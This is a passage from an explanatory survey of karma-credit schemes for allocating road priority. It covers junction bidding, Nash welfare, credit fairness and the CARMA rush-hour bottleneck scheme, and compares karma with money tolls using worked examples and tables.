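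They also assume that drivers agree about which road is better and are in a hurry equally often. If a tenth of the drivers preferred the fixed road and always took it, they would pile up units they never spent. The others would still use the variable road on half their trips, so it would carry 45 percent of all drivers instead of 50. The average trip would take 0.7525 hours instead of 0.75, and lowering the price of the variable road from 10 units to 8 would bring it back to 0.75. Differences in urgency don't affect total delay, but they do affect fairness. A nurse who is in a hurry nine days out of ten gets the fast road on half of all trips, the same as someone who is hardly ever in a hurry.

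Another risk is that drivers could make extra trips on the slow road to earn units, whereas the model assumes that people stay home at random. In the two-road example, a driver needs 20 units to switch a trip from the slow road to the fast one. Earning them takes two extra hours on the slow road, and the switch saves half an hour. This is worthwhile for a driver whose urgent time counts more than four times as much as idle time, such as one whose urgency is 5 on some days and 1 on others. The planner could prevent it by paying for only one or two trips a day.

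Large starting balances can delay the benefits for months. In the published simulation, drivers started with up to 1,000 units, and most could afford the fast road every day, so at first they drove as if there were no prices. The average driver lost about six units a day, and balances took roughly two months to run down. Salazar and colleagues expect balances always to run down, because drivers on a crowded fast road pay more than they earn, but they showed this only in simulation. In the two-road example, if everyone started with 500 units and planned six days ahead, they would all use the variable road for 44 days, and each trip would take an hour.

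Starting everyone with no units is also bad, because they would all have to take the fixed road on the first day. The planner could give each driver a random balance between 0 and 70 units, drawn from the distribution that balances would eventually reach. The variable road would then carry half the drivers from the first morning.

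## Bidding karma for priority at a road junction

Fixed prices work when drivers choose between two roads, because the operator can calculate how traffic should split between them. When two cars reach a junction together, one goes first and the other waits, so there is no split to aim for. Most karma schemes therefore let drivers bid, and the price of priority depends on how much each wants it at that moment.

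### From file sharing to junctions

Karma accounts began as a way to discourage freeloading on early file-sharing networks, where people could download as much as they liked without sharing anything. Vishnumurthy, Chandrakumar and Sirer (2003), in *KARMA*, cite findings that 20 to 40 percent of Napster users and almost 70 percent of Gnutella users shared few files or none. Golle, Leyton-Brown and colleagues had earlier studied payments that would reward sharing, in *Incentives for Sharing in Peer-to-Peer Networks*. Vishnumurthy and colleagues gave each user a single balance, called karma, which rose when the user supplied a file and fell when the user downloaded one. Users whose balance was too low could not download. The aim was to make people give as much as they took, not to identify who needed a file most urgently.

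Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019) applied karma to road junctions in *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, with self-driving cars in mind. Two cars that meet at a junction will probably never meet again, so a driver who gives way can't expect the other to return the favor, but with karma any other car can return it.

In the scheme, each car holds between 0 and 12 units of karma. When two cars meet, each sends a bid no larger than its balance. The higher bidder goes first and pays its bid to the other car, and a coin toss settles ties. If the payment would lift the other car above 12 units, the winner pays only enough to bring it to 12. The total number of units never changes.

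The simulation had 200 cars, each with about 100 meetings. In every meeting a car's urgency was 0 or 3, equally often, and the car that waited received a penalty equal to its urgency. Deciding who waited by coin toss would give each car an average penalty of 0.75 per meeting. A planner who knew every car's urgency could halve that to 0.375, because an urgent car would have to wait only when both cars were urgent.

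How close karma comes to the planner's results depends on how much drivers care about later meetings. A cost at the next meeting counts α times as much as the same cost now, where the discount factor α is between 0 and 1. Drivers with α = 0 bid everything whenever they are urgent, which is only somewhat better than a coin toss. From α = 0.4 upwards, the equilibrium bids did better than bidding one unit when urgent and none otherwise. At 0.85, both the average cost and its spread across cars were very close to those under a planner who always let the more urgent car go first. Censi and colleagues found these equilibria by a trial-and-error computer search, which became unstable from 0.9 upwards, and they had no proof that an equilibrium always exists.

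### Three meetings

*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024), which mainly reports an experiment with people, illustrates the rules with an example in which each car starts with 9 units. A purple car is in a hurry and bids 6 against a blue car's 2. The purple car goes first and pays 6 units, but here the payment goes into a common pot. Suppose other pairs are meeting at the same time and every winner pays 6. The pot then holds 6 units for every two cars, so each car that took part receives 3. The purple car ends with 9 − 6 + 3 = 6 units and the blue car with 12.

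Next, the blue car is in a hurry and bids 6 against the orange car's 3. Then the orange car is in a hurry and bids 6 against the purple car's 1.

| Meeting | Goes first | Purple's balance | Blue's balance | Orange's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Purple meets blue | Purple | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Blue meets orange | Blue | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Orange meets purple | Orange | 9 | 9 | 9 |

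Each of the three cars has gone first when it was in a hurry and waited when it was not, and all three now have the karma they started with.

If the purple car had paid the blue one directly, the purple car would have had 3 units after the first meeting and the blue car 15. The scheme of Censi and colleagues limits balances to 12 units, so the blue car could have accepted only 3 of the 6 units. The balances would then have been 6 and 12, the same as with the pot.

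### The model and its equilibrium

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) built a general model of such meetings in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*. A very large number of drivers repeatedly meet in random pairs. Each driver has a current urgency u and a karma balance k, and other drivers can see neither. Urgency changes from one meeting to the next with fixed probabilities that the driver can't influence. Each driver bids a whole number b from 0 to k, the higher bid wins, and the loser's payoff falls by u.

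The researchers compare two payment rules. Under "pay bid to peer", the winner pays the loser. Under "pay bid to society", the winner pays into a pot, which is shared equally among all drivers. Shares must be whole units, so if the average payment is 2.4, a random 60 percent of drivers get 2 units and the rest get 3.

A unit of karma is worth only what it can do for its owner later. If V(u, k) is the value of being in a given state, the best bid solves

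$$V(u,k)=\max_{0\le b\le k}\Big[-u\,P(\text{wait}\mid b)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,V(u^+,k^+)\Big],$$

where $u^+$ and $k^+$ are the urgency and balance at the next meeting. A higher bid makes waiting less likely but usually leaves less karma for later.

The chance of winning depends on what others bid, which depends on their urgency and balances. A stationary Nash equilibrium is a bidding rule together with a distribution of drivers over all the states, such that two things are true:

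- No driver, in any state, can do better by bidding differently.
- When everyone follows the rule, the distribution after the next round of meetings is the same as before.

Each driver's karma balance goes up and down, but a driver faces the same mix of opponents every day and so doesn't need to forecast how the economy will change.

Elokda and colleagues proved that at least one such equilibrium exists for every average balance. Their proof uses a calculation that takes any guess at the distribution and the bidding rule, and returns the distribution one round later and the best bids against that guess. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this calculation, meaning a guess that it returns unchanged. A generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a fixed point if small changes in the guess never make the results jump and the possible distributions form a suitably bounded set.

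Boundedness is the hardest part to prove because balances have no upper limit. Conservation of karma solves this by keeping the average balance fixed. If the average is 10, at most one driver in a hundred can hold 1,000 units or more, so the distribution can't drift towards infinite balances. The proof therefore depends on the scheme paying out everything it collects. It doesn't show that there is only one equilibrium or that drivers learning by trial and error would find it.

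Equilibrium bids do not reflect urgency exactly. A driver in a great hurry with 2 units of karma can bid only 2, while a driver with 30 may bid 3 even when not in a hurry. The scheme works well if the more urgent driver usually bids more, and whether this happens has to be calculated case by case.

### How far ahead drivers must look

In the main numerical case, urgency is usually 1 but occasionally 10. On some ordinary days, drivers know that their next trip will probably be urgent, such as a drive to the airport in the rush hour. The average balance is 10 and α is 0.98, so a meeting fifty rounds away counts about 36 percent as much as the present one. In equilibrium, drivers bid sparingly on ordinary days and more on urgent ones. A driver who expects an urgent trip next and is short of karma bids nothing, to build up a balance for it.

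Elokda and colleagues then simulated 200 drivers with 1,000 meetings each for many values of α. They compared karma with a coin toss, strict turn-taking, and an all-knowing planner who always gives priority to the more urgent driver.

When drivers ignored the future, paying karma to the other driver worked no better than tossing a coin. Everyone bids their whole balance, so all the karma ends up with one car at a time and the other drivers have nothing to bid. That car then passes all its karma to the next car it meets. Paying into a shared pot kept some turn-taking even then, because everyone regularly gets a share.

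Paying into the pot did better than paying the peer at every α, on both efficiency and fairness. At α = 0.7, many drivers who paid their peers had little karma left when an urgent trip came, whereas the shares from the pot left most drivers with enough to outbid someone in no hurry. Far-sighted drivers avoid running out by saving, so at high α the payment rule hardly mattered, and both rules came close to the all-knowing planner's efficiency. Paying the peer has the advantage of needing no central account. Censi and colleagues suggest that the cars could settle payments between themselves with the technology behind cryptocurrencies.

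Karma was also much fairer than the all-knowing planner. Elokda and colleagues measured fairness by how much drivers differed in the share of meetings they won and in their average cost of waiting. The planner considers only current urgency, so it doesn't compensate drivers who have repeatedly had to wait. Under karma, those drivers have more to bid next time.

Results were worse, however, when drivers looked infinitely far ahead (α = 1). They bid one unit when urgent and nothing otherwise, regardless of how much karma they had. Efficiency remained good, but many urgent drivers had no karma while others held balances they never used to get ahead, and turn-taking largely broke down.

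### When drivers are not alike

In another test, half the drivers had α = 0.7 and the other half 0.99. The patient drivers (α = 0.99) bid slightly less and built up much more karma over time. They won more of their meetings than the impatient drivers and had lower waiting costs, although the gap was fairly small. A tax of 0.005k² units on each balance of k units, shared out equally, closed the gap. It takes half a unit from a driver with 10 units and 8 units from a driver with 40, so it discourages hoarding but hardly affects ordinary saving.

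Elokda and colleagues mixed ordinary drivers, who are in a hurry 10 percent of the time, with drivers who are in a hurry more often. The table gives the percentage of meetings in which each group goes first.

| Often-urgent drivers | Ordinary, karma | Often-urgent, karma | Ordinary, all-knowing planner | Often-urgent, all-knowing planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of drivers, urgent 20% of the time | 50.3 | 47.3 | 49.5 | 54.5 |
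| 10% of drivers, urgent 50% of the time | 50.7 | 43.6 | 48.0 | 68.0 |
| 50% of drivers, urgent 20% of the time | 52.6 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 50% of drivers, urgent 50% of the time | 53.8 | 46.2 | 40.0 | 60.0 |

Under karma, drivers who are often in a hurry go first slightly less often than the others. Everyone receives the same shares from the pot and spends them in the long run, so a group that wins less must spend more karma on each win. These drivers compete for priority on more days but have no more karma to bid, so they have to choose which of their urgent trips matter most.

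### What karma maximizes

Whether that result is fair depends on how one person's hurry compares with another's. In 2025, Elokda and colleagues argued that a scheme should avoid such comparisons altogether and aim for the highest long-run Nash welfare:

$$W=\prod_i\left(r_i-r_i^0\right)^{w_i}.$$

Here $r_i$ is person i's average benefit over a long time, $r_i^0$ is their benefit under a stated fallback, such as having no priority lane, and $w_i$ is a weight, normally 1 for everybody. When every weight is 1, W is the product of everyone's gains over the fallback.

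Multiplying drivers' gains lets a planner compare schemes without a common scale for people's needs. Suppose scheme X gives two drivers gains of 2 and 2, while scheme Y gives them 1 and 3. The products are 4 and 3, so X is better. If the second driver now reports every gain as ten times larger, the products become 40 and 30, and X is still better. The sums, however, go from 4 each to 22 for X and 31 for Y, so a driver who exaggerates this way can sway a planner who adds gains but not one who multiplies them.

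Elokda and colleagues also appeal to a theorem from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. The theorem assumes that one person's gains can't be measured against another's. Given a fallback, Nash welfare is then the only measure that both ranks an outcome higher if some people gain and nobody loses, and ranks any two outcomes based only on people's benefits in those two. The measure is named after John Nash, who in 1950 proposed the same product as the solution to a bargain in which each side can fall back on the status quo.

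Their main theorem is that, under a certain condition, the allocation with the highest Nash welfare is an equilibrium of a karma economy. It applies to settings like a fast lane, where many drivers bid at once and every winner pays the lowest winning bid, not to two cars at a junction. It also assumes that drivers are infinitely patient, that the price is steady, and that karma budgets need to balance only on average.

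The argument compares a planner's choices with a driver's. Let $G_i$ be driver i's total gain and s the time the lane saves. One more entry on a day of urgency u raises the logarithm of W by $w_i\,u\,s/G_i$. The planner therefore admits the driver on days when

$$u\,s\ \ge\ \lambda\,\frac{G_i}{w_i},$$

where the cut-off λ is just high enough to keep the lane from overfilling. A driver with a limited karma budget behaves in the same way, entering when u times s exceeds the price in karma multiplied by what a unit of karma is worth to that driver. If the price equals λ and a unit is worth $G_i/w_i$, the driver enters on exactly the days the planner would choose.

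The driver must also have enough karma for those entries, and the theorem's condition, which Elokda and colleagues call Nash balance, ensures this. Everyone pays the same price and receives karma in proportion to their weight, so with a single lane the condition holds when the planner's best plan also gives people entries in proportion to their weights. If the weights are equal, the plan must give everyone the same number of entries. It does so if all drivers have the same pattern of urgent and ordinary days, even if some feel every delay more strongly than others. It also does so if places are so scarce that nobody gets one on all of their most urgent days.

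The condition can fail when drivers' urgency patterns differ. Suppose a lane has room for half the drivers and saves everyone the same amount of time. Half the drivers have an urgency of 1 every day, and the others have an urgency of 10 one day in ten and 1 on the other days.

| Rule | Steady drivers enter on | Drivers with emergencies enter on | Gain of steady drivers | Gain of drivers with emergencies | Product |
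|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karma | 50% of days | 50% of days | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Highest Nash welfare | 90% of days | 10% of days | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Drivers with emergencies get most of their benefit from a few trips, so the planner gives them priority only on those. If the planner had to rely on what people reported, these drivers would gain by inventing more emergencies. Karma avoids this problem by giving everyone equal access, but it does not reach the highest Nash welfare. Elokda and colleagues argue that the condition is not very restrictive, though they have not worked out exactly when it holds.

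### People whose need is always greater

Like the fixed prices on two roads, karma bidding gives nothing extra to someone who is always in a hurry. A planner can change this by giving some drivers a higher weight, so that they receive more karma. If 100 drivers with equal weights share a lane with 20 places, each can enter on 20 percent of days. If ten of them are emergency carers with a weight of 2, they receive twice as much karma as the others and can enter on about 36 percent of days, and everyone else on about 18 percent.

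An obvious objection is that people do compare one person's needs with another's, and with good reason. Few would say that a dialysis patient's journey and a shopping trip have equal claims to a fast road because each is part of an ordinary day for the person making it. Nash welfare rules out giving the patient priority on the ground of greater need. The weights allow it, but only because somebody has judged the patient's need to be greater, which the theory was meant to avoid. That judgment also has to come from outside the scheme, because neither bids nor balances can show which driver is the patient.

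Elokda and colleagues reply that ranking people by absolute urgency also harms some of them. In their example, four groups of drivers have the same average urgency but different patterns. If a planner fills the priority lane with the most urgent drivers, the group with constant urgency never gets in, because enough drivers from the other groups are always more urgent, whereas every group gains under Nash welfare. If urgency reflects how often people run late, ranking by urgency punishes punctual drivers, who could get in only by exaggerating.

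The choice of fallback raises a similar difficulty. A driver who lives far from work may lose more time than others in the fallback, and a scheme that measures only gains from that point does not correct for this. According to Elokda and colleagues, whether it should is an open policy question.

### Hoarders, newcomers and extra accounts

Some drivers could accumulate karma forever. Elokda and colleagues describe a case with two resources in which most people prefer the first and a small minority wants only the second. The second can take so little karma to win that the minority always gets it and still receives more karma than it spends. As the minority's balances grow, everyone else has less and less to bid, and no equilibrium exists.

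A cap on balances stops drivers from accumulating karma indefinitely. In one experiment, drivers who reached 18 units received no more, and the others shared the surplus. The drawback is that a driver at the cap earns nothing by giving way.

Occasional drivers also make it hard to decide how to share out the pot. If it pays 3 units a day to every account, someone who drives once a month arrives with 90 units and can outbid the daily commuters. If it pays only the people who drove that day, the same person collects 3 units a month and may have too little for a rare emergency. The model for the pot doesn't address this problem because it assumes that everyone has a meeting in every round.

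Newcomers need a starting balance, and people who leave either take karma with them or leave the remaining users with too much. The file-sharing scheme of Vishnumurthy and colleagues adjusted all balances every few months to keep the average per active user constant. Suppose 1,000 users hold 10,000 units, and 200 of them spend everything and leave. The remaining 800 then hold an average of 12.5 units each, so the scheme multiplies every balance by 0.8 to bring the average back to 10.

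A starting balance also rewards people who open several accounts, or who spend everything and sign up again under a new name. Vishnumurthy and colleagues made each new user's computer solve a mathematical puzzle, which slows account creation but doesn't stop it. On a road, the temptation is stronger because every extra account would collect a daily share of the pot. An operator could allow one account per licensed driver, but it would need to know who is driving.

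### A limit on repaying the generous

Even with honest accounts, a scheme that remembers who gave way can reward people for misstating their needs. Zahedi and Freeman (2026) proved this in *Credit Fairness* for a simpler problem, in which people pool a resource they own, such as computing time. Each member contributes a fixed amount every round, but their needs vary from round to round, and they have no use for more than they need.

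Splitting each round's supply evenly among those who want it can be very unfair. Suppose three members contribute one unit each per round. Two of them want 2 units in each of three rounds, while the third wants nothing until the last round and then wants 6. Over the three rounds, the even split gives the first two members 4 units each and the third, who lent out 2 units earlier, only 1.

Credit fairness rules this out. A scheme is credit fair if it keeps a ledger in which members gain credit by lending and lose it by borrowing, and gives members with credit priority in getting back what they lent. In the example, the third member would get all 3 units in the last round, and everyone would end up with 3.

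Zahedi and Freeman asked whether such a scheme could also be Pareto efficient and strategyproof. Pareto efficiency here means that nothing goes to waste while somebody still wants it, and strategyproofness means that nobody can ever gain by misreporting what they need. They proved that no scheme can have all three properties if it is anonymous, treating members alike whatever their names.

The proof uses an example with three members, A, B and C, who each contribute one unit per round for five rounds. Over those rounds, A truly needs 1, 2, 0, 0 and 3 units, B needs 3, 0, 1, 1 and 2, and C needs 0, 2, 2, 2 and 0. Credit fairness, efficiency and anonymity together determine every allocation.

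| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's units if A is honest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| A's units if A claims to need nothing in round 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

If A is honest, C is the only lender in round 1 and gets the spare unit in round 2. If A pretends to need nothing, A lends a unit too. A and C then have equal credit and split the supply in round 2. B has also borrowed so much that A can claim everything in round 5. A gives up one unit and gets one and a half back. The extra half comes from C, who ends with 5.5 units instead of 6.

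A scheme can have any two of the three properties. The even split is efficient and strategyproof but not credit fair, while giving everyone their own contribution in every round is credit fair and strategyproof but inefficient. Zahedi and Freeman designed LendRecoup, which is credit fair and efficient, and under which nobody can gain in a round by lying in that round. They also proved that no credit fair and efficient scheme leaves members worse off than if they had kept their own contributions.

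In tests on records of computing demand from a Google data center, about 36 percent of members lost by taking part in an earlier sharing scheme, also called Karma, while none lost under LendRecoup. The earlier scheme shares only its name and the idea of credits with bidding at junctions.

The theorem does not apply directly to roads, because a unit in the pool is worth the same in every round, while some trips matter more than others. A road scheme is meant to let drivers give way on a quiet day and save karma for an urgent one, and a low bid misreports nothing. But if a scheme gave priority to drivers who reported the least past travel, a driver could do what A did and give up a trip of ordinary importance to get priority later.

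## Bidding karma for a fast lane in the morning rush

At a junction, two cars compete to cross first. In the morning rush, thousands of commuters want to cross the same bridge at about the same time, and they can avoid one another by leaving earlier or later. A scheme for the rush hour therefore has to influence when people travel as well as which lane they use.

### Why a queue forms, and the toll that removes it

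Vickrey, who had proposed higher charges at busy times in New York, published the standard model of the morning rush in 1969. In the model, all commuters pass through one bottleneck, such as a bridge, which lets through a fixed number of cars a minute. They would all like to arrive at the same time, but the bridge can't carry them all at once, so each commuter has to choose between sitting in a queue and arriving early or late.

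*CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022) uses this model with 9,000 commuters and a bridge that carries 60 cars a minute, so the rush lasts 150 minutes. On a day of ordinary urgency, an hour in the queue costs a commuter 6.4 units, arriving an hour early costs 4, and arriving an hour late costs 16. On a more urgent day, all three costs rise by the same factor.

With no policy, commuters adjust their departures until every arrival time costs the same. The first and last commuters meet no queue, but one is early and the other late. Their costs are equal if the first arrives two hours early (2 × 4) and the last half an hour late (0.5 × 16). Everyone's cost is then

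$$c^*=\frac{\beta\gamma}{\beta+\gamma}\cdot\frac{N}{s}=3.2\times 2.5=8,$$

where β and γ are the hourly costs of arriving early and late, N is the number of commuters and s is the number of cars the bridge carries in an hour. Someone who arrives exactly on time bears the whole 8 units in the queue, which means waiting 8/6.4 hours, or 75 minutes. The wait rises steadily from zero to 75 minutes and then falls back to zero, so the average is 37.5 minutes.

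The queue wastes time without getting anyone across sooner, because the bridge carries 60 cars a minute however many are waiting. Vickrey's toll replaces the wait with a payment that rises by 4 units an hour, from zero at the start of the rush to 8 units at the desired arrival time, then falls by 16 units an hour. Every arrival time still costs 8 units in total, but commuters reach the bridge at 60 a minute and nobody queues. The toll averages 4 units per commuter, and the authority keeps the whole gain unless it refunds the money, as in the two-road example.

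An authority may be able to charge for only part of the road. In the CARMA study, the fast lane carries 12 of the road's 60 cars a minute. The best toll on that lane alone keeps it free of queues, but the 80 percent of commuters in the slow lane still wait 37.5 minutes on average. The average wait over all commuters falls to 30 minutes.

To set this toll, the authority must know how much commuters value their time, because the toll has to rise faster when the people using the lane are in a greater hurry. Other researchers have replaced money with tradable travel credits, but the authority must still choose how many credits to charge at each time of day.

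### Bids for a place at a given time

CARMA leaves the price to the commuters. The scheme divides the morning into 15-minute slots, so the fast lane has 180 places in each. Every day runs as follows:

1. Each commuter chooses a departure slot and bids a whole number of karma units, up to their balance.
2. In each slot, the 180 highest bidders enter the fast lane and pay their bids. Everyone else takes the slow lane and pays nothing.
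3. At the end of the day, the scheme shares the payments equally among all commuters, including those who used the fast lane.

The threshold bid is the lowest bid that can still win. Suppose a slot has 180 places, 150 people bid 5 or more, and 60 bid 4. The threshold is 4, and the 60 people who bid it draw lots for the remaining 30 places. In *A Fair and Efficient Bottleneck Congestion Management with CARMA* (Cenedese, Elokda and colleagues, 2025), people who don't want to take part can use the slow lane.

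Elokda and colleagues look for the same kind of equilibrium as in the junction model, but commuters now choose departure times as well as bids. Their earlier proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't apply directly, because a single bidder's chance of entry is poorly defined when nobody else in the slot makes the same bid. They fix this by leaving a tiny part of the fast lane empty.

In the first experiment, all commuters are alike. Each has an urgency of 6 on a fifth of days and 1 on the rest, and the average karma balance is 10 units. In equilibrium, commuters tend to bid below the threshold on ordinary days, which saves karma, and exactly at the threshold on urgent days. Those with more karma leave closer to the ideal time and bid more.

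The threshold bid peaks at the desired arrival time and falls in a straight line on either side. It has nearly the same shape as the best toll, although no authority sets it. The toll and CARMA each cut the average queue by about 20 percent, to around 30 minutes, and the average cost by about 30 percent.

### Paying people to travel early or late

The toll in that comparison does nothing to reduce waste in the slow lane, where most of it occurs. Elokda and colleagues tried to reduce this waste with a variant called CARMA+, which changes only how the scheme redistributes the karma it collects. Commuters who leave at the very beginning or end of the rush receive four times as much karma as those who leave in the middle.

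In the slow lane, the wait at the desired time has to be long enough to make people indifferent between that time and the edges of the rush. If leaving at the edge also earns karma, a shorter wait is enough. For example, if the extra karma is worth 2 units of cost to a commuter, the cost at the edges falls from 8 to 6, and the longest wait falls from 75 minutes to about 56.

In the simulation, CARMA+ cut the average queue by 36 percent and the average cost by 16 percent compared with the fast-lane toll. The table also gives the result of a toll on both lanes, calculated from the bottleneck model. The costs exclude tolls, as if the authority refunded them, and are divided by the average urgency of 2.

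| Policy | Average queue | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 minutes | 8 |
| Best toll on the fast lane | 30 minutes | 5.6 |
| CARMA | About 30 minutes | About 5.6 |
| CARMA+ | About 19 minutes | About 4.7 |
| Best toll on both lanes | 0 | 2.4 |

CARMA+ therefore performs better than a toll on one lane but much worse than a toll on the whole bridge. Elokda and colleagues chose its rewards by rule of thumb, so a better design could narrow the gap. They expect that finding the best design would require information about commuters that the basic scheme doesn't need, such as when they want to arrive.

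### Why everybody gains

Elokda and colleagues judge fairness by each commuter's long-run average cost divided by that commuter's average urgency. This normalized cost stays the same if someone's urgency is ten times larger every day, as it might be for a person with ten times the income. They prove two results about it for the case where commuters want to arrive at the same time and karma is shared out equally, so the proofs don't cover CARMA+.

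Karma bidding has an equilibrium in which rich and poor commuters have the same normalized cost, provided both groups have the same pattern of urgent and ordinary days. Suppose every delay costs the rich six times as much money as it costs the poor. If everyone is poor at equilibrium and some commuters then become rich without changing their behavior, the bids and the traffic stay the same. Every possible choice now costs a rich commuter six times as much as before, so the choice that was best is still best. The same behavior is therefore an equilibrium for the mixed population.

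This argument shows only that a fair equilibrium exists, and there could be others in which the groups behave differently. Elokda and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium the gap between the groups shrinks to zero as commuters become more patient. Someone with little karma can always bid nothing until they have as much as someone better off, and the wait hardly matters to a person who looks far ahead. The researchers suggest that giving commuters daily feedback on their choices could make them more patient and the scheme fairer.

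The second result is that CARMA is a strong Pareto improvement over having no policy, so every type of commuter ends up with a normalized cost below 8. It holds however patient people are and however their urgency patterns differ. The proof has two steps:

- **Nobody does worse on any day.** Suppose there were a queue two hours before the desired arrival time. People in it would bear a cost above 8, so they would move to any later slot in the rush that had no queue or had room in the fast lane. Every slot would therefore need a queue and a full fast lane, which would take more than 9,000 cars. So there is no queue at that time, and anyone can leave then, bid nothing and bear a normalized cost of exactly 8.
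- **Everybody does better on some days.** If nobody ever bid, a single unit of karma would buy a place in the fast lane at the ideal time, and somebody would bid it. The scheme therefore always has payments to share out. A commuter who saves these shares will eventually have enough to enter the fast lane at a better time, and that day costs less than 8.

Both results also depend on the costs of queueing, arriving early and arriving late being in the same ratio for everyone. A shift worker who would lose a day's pay by being late, but doesn't mind waiting in the car, breaks this assumption. Elokda and colleagues leave such differences to later work.

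### Commuters who differ

In one experiment, 80 percent of commuters had a constant value of time of 1, representing low incomes, and the other 20 percent had a constant value of 6, representing high incomes. With the best toll, high-income commuters fill the fast lane every day and never queue, while low-income commuters queue for an average of about 37 minutes. Under CARMA, each group gets fast-lane places in proportion to its size, and both groups have the same average queuing time and normalized cost.

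In a second experiment, four equally large groups had the same average urgency but different patterns. The bottleneck formulas give their queues under the toll:

| Group | Ordinary urgency | High urgency | Share of urgent days | Average queue under the toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 10% | 33.8 minutes |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 20% | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 50% | 18.8 minutes |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Every day the same | 37.5 minutes |

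The toll admits everyone whose urgency that day is 3 or more. Group 4's urgency never reaches 3, so it never uses the fast lane and gains nothing, although its average urgency is the same as everyone else's. Under CARMA all four groups gain, and their costs differ much less.

Under CARMA, the groups that queue longer generally have lower costs, because they wait on the days when it matters least. Group 1 holds the most karma, because it gives way on ordinary days and saves for its rare emergencies. Steady commuters like those in group 4 tend to use the fast lane whenever they have enough karma.

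In the last experiment, commuters no longer all wanted to arrive at the same time. When a fifth of them wanted to arrive an hour before the others, the early group queued for an average of 18.8 minutes with no policy, 15 with the toll and 8.9 with CARMA. The others queued for 42.2, 33.8 and 35.4 minutes. When half of commuters wanted to arrive early, both groups queued less under CARMA than under the toll. The toll figures come from formulas for continuous time and the CARMA figures from 15-minute slots, which may explain some of these differences.

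In a third variation, two percent of commuters wanted to arrive before the rush began. They could travel on time with a bid of zero, so they never spent karma and would eventually have collected all of it. As at the junction, a cap on balances solved this. Elokda and colleagues set the cap at 30 units, three times the average, which hardly affected the results for everyone else.

### An objection from an economist

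An economist who adds up costs in money would say that the normalized measure misses a loss. In the experiment with constant values of time, CARMA gives most of the fast lane to people who would pay 1 to avoid a delay that others would pay 6 to avoid. The table shows each group's average cost in money, including tolls and refunds, calculated from the bottleneck formulas.

| Scheme | Low-income commuter | High-income commuter | Average |
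|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 8 | 48 | 16 |
| Fast-lane toll, authority keeps the money | 8 | 48 | 16 |
| CARMA | 7.2 | 43.2 | 14.4 |
| Fast-lane toll, equal refund | 3.2 | 43.2 | 11.2 |

Elokda and colleagues report that only high-income commuters benefit from the toll, but they leave out the toll payments, which average 24 units and cancel the whole benefit. If the authority keeps the money, nobody gains. If it refunds the money equally, high-income commuters do exactly as well as under CARMA and low-income commuters do much better.

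Elokda and colleagues reply that money is not an objective measure of need, because people's sensitivity to it varies with wealth. They consider a policy fair if everyone has an equal chance to use the fast lane over time and can do so on the days that are urgent for them. This is a good response to the results in the last column, which counts a rich person's minute as worth six times a poor person's, but it doesn't address the other two columns, which compare each group only with itself.

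The case for karma here therefore rests on two other points. Governments, like New York's, often don't pay refunds, and the refunded toll leaves low-income commuters better off financially but in the slow lane every day. In the first experiment, where commuters differ only in which days are urgent, the refunded toll and CARMA give everyone about the same cost.

Within the lane, karma also passes Manville's test of a fair price, since a place takes the most karma when demand is highest. But people who breathe the exhaust or ride a delayed bus receive no karma, whereas toll revenue could be used to compensate them.

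### Karma for entering a city

In *Fair Money*, Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis (2024) suggest using karma instead of a city congestion charge. People would earn it on days when they don't drive into the city and spend it on days when they do. As at the junction, it would be hard to decide who can earn karma, since a resident without a car would collect it every day and never use it. The amount in circulation also matters, because people hoard karma when there is too little of it and have no reason to give way when there is too much.

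The case study covers two routes from New Jersey to Manhattan in an imagined week when an accident has closed the Holland Tunnel. Each hour, 10,000 vehicles choose between the Lincoln Tunnel, which takes 35 minutes when empty, and the George Washington Bridge, which takes 40. If drivers choose freely, about 62 percent take the tunnel and the average trip takes 45 minutes. At the optimum, 40 percent take the tunnel and the average is 40.75 minutes.

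Riehl and colleagues gave the simulated drivers New York salaries and ten levels of urgency, and assumed that a driver's value of time is the hourly wage multiplied by the urgency. A charge of $18.42 for the tunnel produces the optimal split, as does a karma scheme in which drivers compete in pairs and the winner must also bid at least 5.36 units.

With the money charge, about 20 percent of the lowest earners use the tunnel, compared with 95 percent of the highest. With karma, the share is 40 percent at every income. Drivers in the tunnel also have slightly more urgent trips on average with karma (2.32) than with money (2.14). But at the highest levels of urgency, almost everyone uses the tunnel with the money charge, compared with only about 75 percent with karma.

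| Average cost per driver | No price | Money | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | $2.19 | $2.53 | $2.53 |
| Fees | $0 | $7.33 | $0 |
| Time | $86.84 | $71.97 | $78.66 |
| Total | $89.03 | $81.84 | $81.20 |

The average cost is 64 cents lower with karma than with the money charge because Riehl and colleagues count the fees as a loss. If the authority refunded the fees, the average cost with the money charge would be about $74.50, almost $7 less than with karma.

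Karma's advantage over money in selecting urgent trips also depends on the population. A money charge gets worse at selecting them as incomes become more unequal, while karma is unaffected. Riehl and colleagues found that karma overtakes money at a Gini coefficient between 0.35 and 0.38, and they put New York's at about 0.375. Karma did better than money in two of their three urgency scenarios and slightly worse in the third, in which high urgency was more common.

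Cities have other scarce resources besides roads. *To Travel Quickly or to Park Conveniently* (2024) models drivers who want both fast highways and parking in the center, with a separate karma currency for each resource. Some drivers care more about one than the other, so the study examines how to link the two currencies, ranking outcomes by Nash welfare. The rules for distributing karma strongly affected who got what, but the exchange rate between the currencies had little effect.

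In their 2025 paper on karma and Nash welfare, Elokda and colleagues write that a city could combine transport and electricity in one karma economy, so that someone who gives way on the road gets priority for power, or keep the two separate, so that each is fair on its own.

### Time-varying tolls on a network

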